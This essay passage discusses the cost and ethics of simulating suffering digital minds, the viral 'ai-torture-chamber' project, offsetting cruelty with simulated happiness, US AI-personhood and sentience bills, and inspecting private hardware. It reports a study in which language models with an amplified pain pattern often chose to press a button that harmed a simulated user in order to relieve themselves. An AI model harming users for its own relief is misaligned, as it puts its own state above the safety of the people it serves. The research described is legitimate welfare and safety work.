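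A mindless imitation should take less computing than a simulated mind, if it can be convincing without becoming a mind. Bostrom discusses "shadow-people", whom a simulator models only in enough detail to fool the fully simulated people around them. He finds it unclear how much less computing they would take than fully simulated people. He also doubts that anything could behave exactly like a human without conscious experience.

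Many customers would accept something much cruder. In October 2026 a programmer published a project called "ai-torture-chamber", which amplifies a pain-related pattern in the internal activity of small language models, making them produce elaborate descriptions of distress. According to Tom's Guide's *An AI ‘torture chamber’ went viral*, another developer, Lynn Cole, reported reproducing the effect on a single gaming graphics card.

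The model Cole used has about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it produces. To produce 20 of these a second, the model needs about 1.6 × 10^11 operations per second. Under the same assumptions that put the cost of running a human mind at $22,000 a year, running this model costs less than $4 a year.

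People disagree about whether this is only an imitation. Cole repeated the experiment with text about constipation instead of pain, and the model reportedly produced complaints about being unable to pass stool. The model has no bowels, so its description of a condition is poor evidence that it has the condition.

The preprint behind the project, by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg, also examined how models behave. NDTV's *AI Chose To 'Hurt' Humans When Faced With 'Pain'. What Researchers Found* describes a test in which models could press a button for relief, but this would cause simulated harm to a user. Two models normally pressed it in 0 to 4 per cent of their first decisions, but in 25 to 71 per cent when the researchers amplified the pain pattern. The models pressed the button again in 88 to 97 per cent of trials when it failed to reduce the signal, compared with 24 to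 72 per cent when it worked.

Berg told Nautilus, in *Can AI "Feel" Pain?*, that the study does not settle whether the models feel anything. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. If they are right, language models are the cheap, harmless imitation that the substitution argument needs. Otherwise, customers who think they are buying an imitation may be paying very little to make a real victim suffer.

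The more a customer demands of an imitation victim, the harder it is to be sure that it feels nothing. A recording is enough if the victim only has to scream for a minute, but a victim that remembers yesterday, bargains and looks for a way out needs a far more elaborate program, which is more expensive and more likely to feel something.

### Paying to make up for cruelty

Low prices also help people who oppose cruelty. Shulman expects that if happiness is cheap to create, people will create some, partly to ease their consciences, as people now buy carbon offsets and Catholics once bought indulgences. If no law forbids unpleasant simulations, he thinks a passionate minority could run enough hedonium to offset a much greater quantity of them.

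This would take relatively little computing because an entertainment victim is not designed to suffer as much as possible, whereas hedonium would produce as much pleasure as possible. Suppose a chip running hedonium produces 100 times as much happiness as a chip running an entertainment victim produces suffering. (The figure is invented and assumes that the two can be compared.) Then 10,000 hedonium chips could offset a million chips running victims. But the minority would lose this advantage if a sadist ran dolorium, which would produce as much suffering as possible. If pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient to produce, as Shulman expects by default, the minority would need as much energy as the sadist.

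A serious objection to offsetting is that it does nothing for the victim. A carbon offset, if it works, removes as much carbon from the atmosphere as the buyer added, so it spares the people whom the emissions would have harmed. Running hedonium on another computer leaves the person in the simulation suffering just as much. That person has no reason to be satisfied with the offset, even if someone who subtracts the world's total suffering from its total happiness might be.

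Even if only the totals matter, offsetting suffering with happiness becomes expensive when suffering counts for more. Bostrom and Shulman write that reducing suffering deserves "great weight", especially when the suffering is severe. If one unit of suffering weighed as much as ten units of happiness, the minority in the example would need 100,000 chips.

The minority could instead pay sadists to stop. This would help the victims, but it would also reward anyone who threatened to start, so it might attract extortionists. A law against cruelty would not have this problem.

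### What the law does so far

A ban can be useful without catching every offender, because the risk of punishment raises the expected cost of cruelty. If a mind-year costs $220 and an offender has a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine, the expected cost rises to $1,220. This would deter a person with only a weak desire to be cruel, but not a fanatic who ignores the price.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that digital people will by default have no legal rights, and that almost nobody has tried to work out what protections they should have. It suggests minimum standards for the minds people may create. For example, a sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its situation. It also suggests a ban on simulating living people without their consent, which would outlaw the most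 obvious form of digital revenge.

Several American states are moving in the opposite direction. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count 12 states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September 2026.

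A personhood ban need not prevent a law against cruelty. Idaho's 2022 bill also denied personhood to animals, and people can still be prosecuted for cruelty to animals there. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin are a bigger obstacle because they declare that AI systems are not sentient. A court could hardly convict someone of cruelty to a being that is legally unable to feel. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that such bills include no way to correct the declaration if it proves false.

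The torture chamber has led to calls for rules. A petition, *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards*, asks American policymakers and AI companies to stop people from deliberately manipulating states that might matter to an AI's welfare without justification and oversight. Berg, who condemned the project, is working with others on standards like those for research on humans and animals, according to Independent en Español's *Hombre crea una “cámara de tortura” para IA*.

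Critics also asked GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove it. Independent en Español found that it no longer seemed to be available, but Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Bên trong thí nghiệm ép mô hình AI phát tín hiệu* reports that GitHub kept it and added a content warning. Removal would achieve little because Cole had already copied the code. Research standards would not bind a hobbyist at home.

### Inspecting private computers

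Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold a digital mind, including privately owned computers. Someone could create a mind, imprison it and mistreat it without outsiders noticing, so they suggest services like those that protect children from abuse.

A forum writer who called for more work on enforcement addressed the objection that people can already torture animals in secret. The writer argued that digital minds could be designed to suffer far more intensely than any animal, and perhaps for much longer. A few undetected offenders could therefore do much more harm than they can today.

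Rules on computing power were written for much larger projects. The European Union imposes extra duties on AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A simulated mind that needs 10^15 operations per second would take 317 years to use that many. An American order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster just below that limit could have run almost 100,000 such minds at once.

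*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends exempting consumer-scale hardware from such controls, partly to protect privacy. This makes sense if the danger comes from huge AI systems that only large companies can build. But if the lowest estimates of the computing power a mind needs are right, a ban on simulated cruelty would have to cover home computers.

Monitoring tools also aren't designed to detect suffering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to control computing through hardware. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, but these records do not cover machines people keep on their own premises. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who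 try to disguise their work. Meters built into chips could count operations, but nobody could tell from the count whether the program is suffering.

An inspector would have to examine the program itself and know which computations hurt. The pain pattern that Berg and his colleagues found might be a first step towards identifying them in language models, if it has anything to do with real pain, but it might also appear in a contented actor playing a victim. Inspectors must be able to tell imitations from real victims if the law allows imitations, while banning both removes the harmless alternative for people who only want entertainment.

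Examining every program on a private computer would normally expose everything stored there, including the owner's letters and medical records. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. Its code could be public, so owners could check how it works.

Cheap computing would make such inspectors affordable. An inspector that needed one H100 and spent an hour a week on each machine would cost $130 per machine a year at $2.50 an hour, or $1.30 if prices fell a hundredfold. The larger risk is that a government with access to every computer could replace the forgetful inspector with one that remembers. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that cryptography could make some activities easier to hide.

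### Places that inspectors cannot reach

A ruler who wants a digital hell will not let foreign inspectors look for it. Other countries could try to control his supply of chips, but Ansari finds that the tools most needed to verify treaties are the least developed. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may spread to more countries, making it harder to require the meters everywhere.

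Bostrom notes that an advanced civilisation that agreed some simulations were immoral would still need a social structure that could enforce a ban everywhere. Enforcement becomes harder if people settle in space, where Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources and populations to be. They want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, though they are concerned about conflict over resources and unsafe AI rather than cruelty.

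Any such agreement would have to be in place before colonists got a head start, as would the strong central government Hanson imagined. The probes in Shulman's colonisation argument could carry a ban on cruelty as easily as instructions to create happy lives, but whoever launched them would have to choose to include it.
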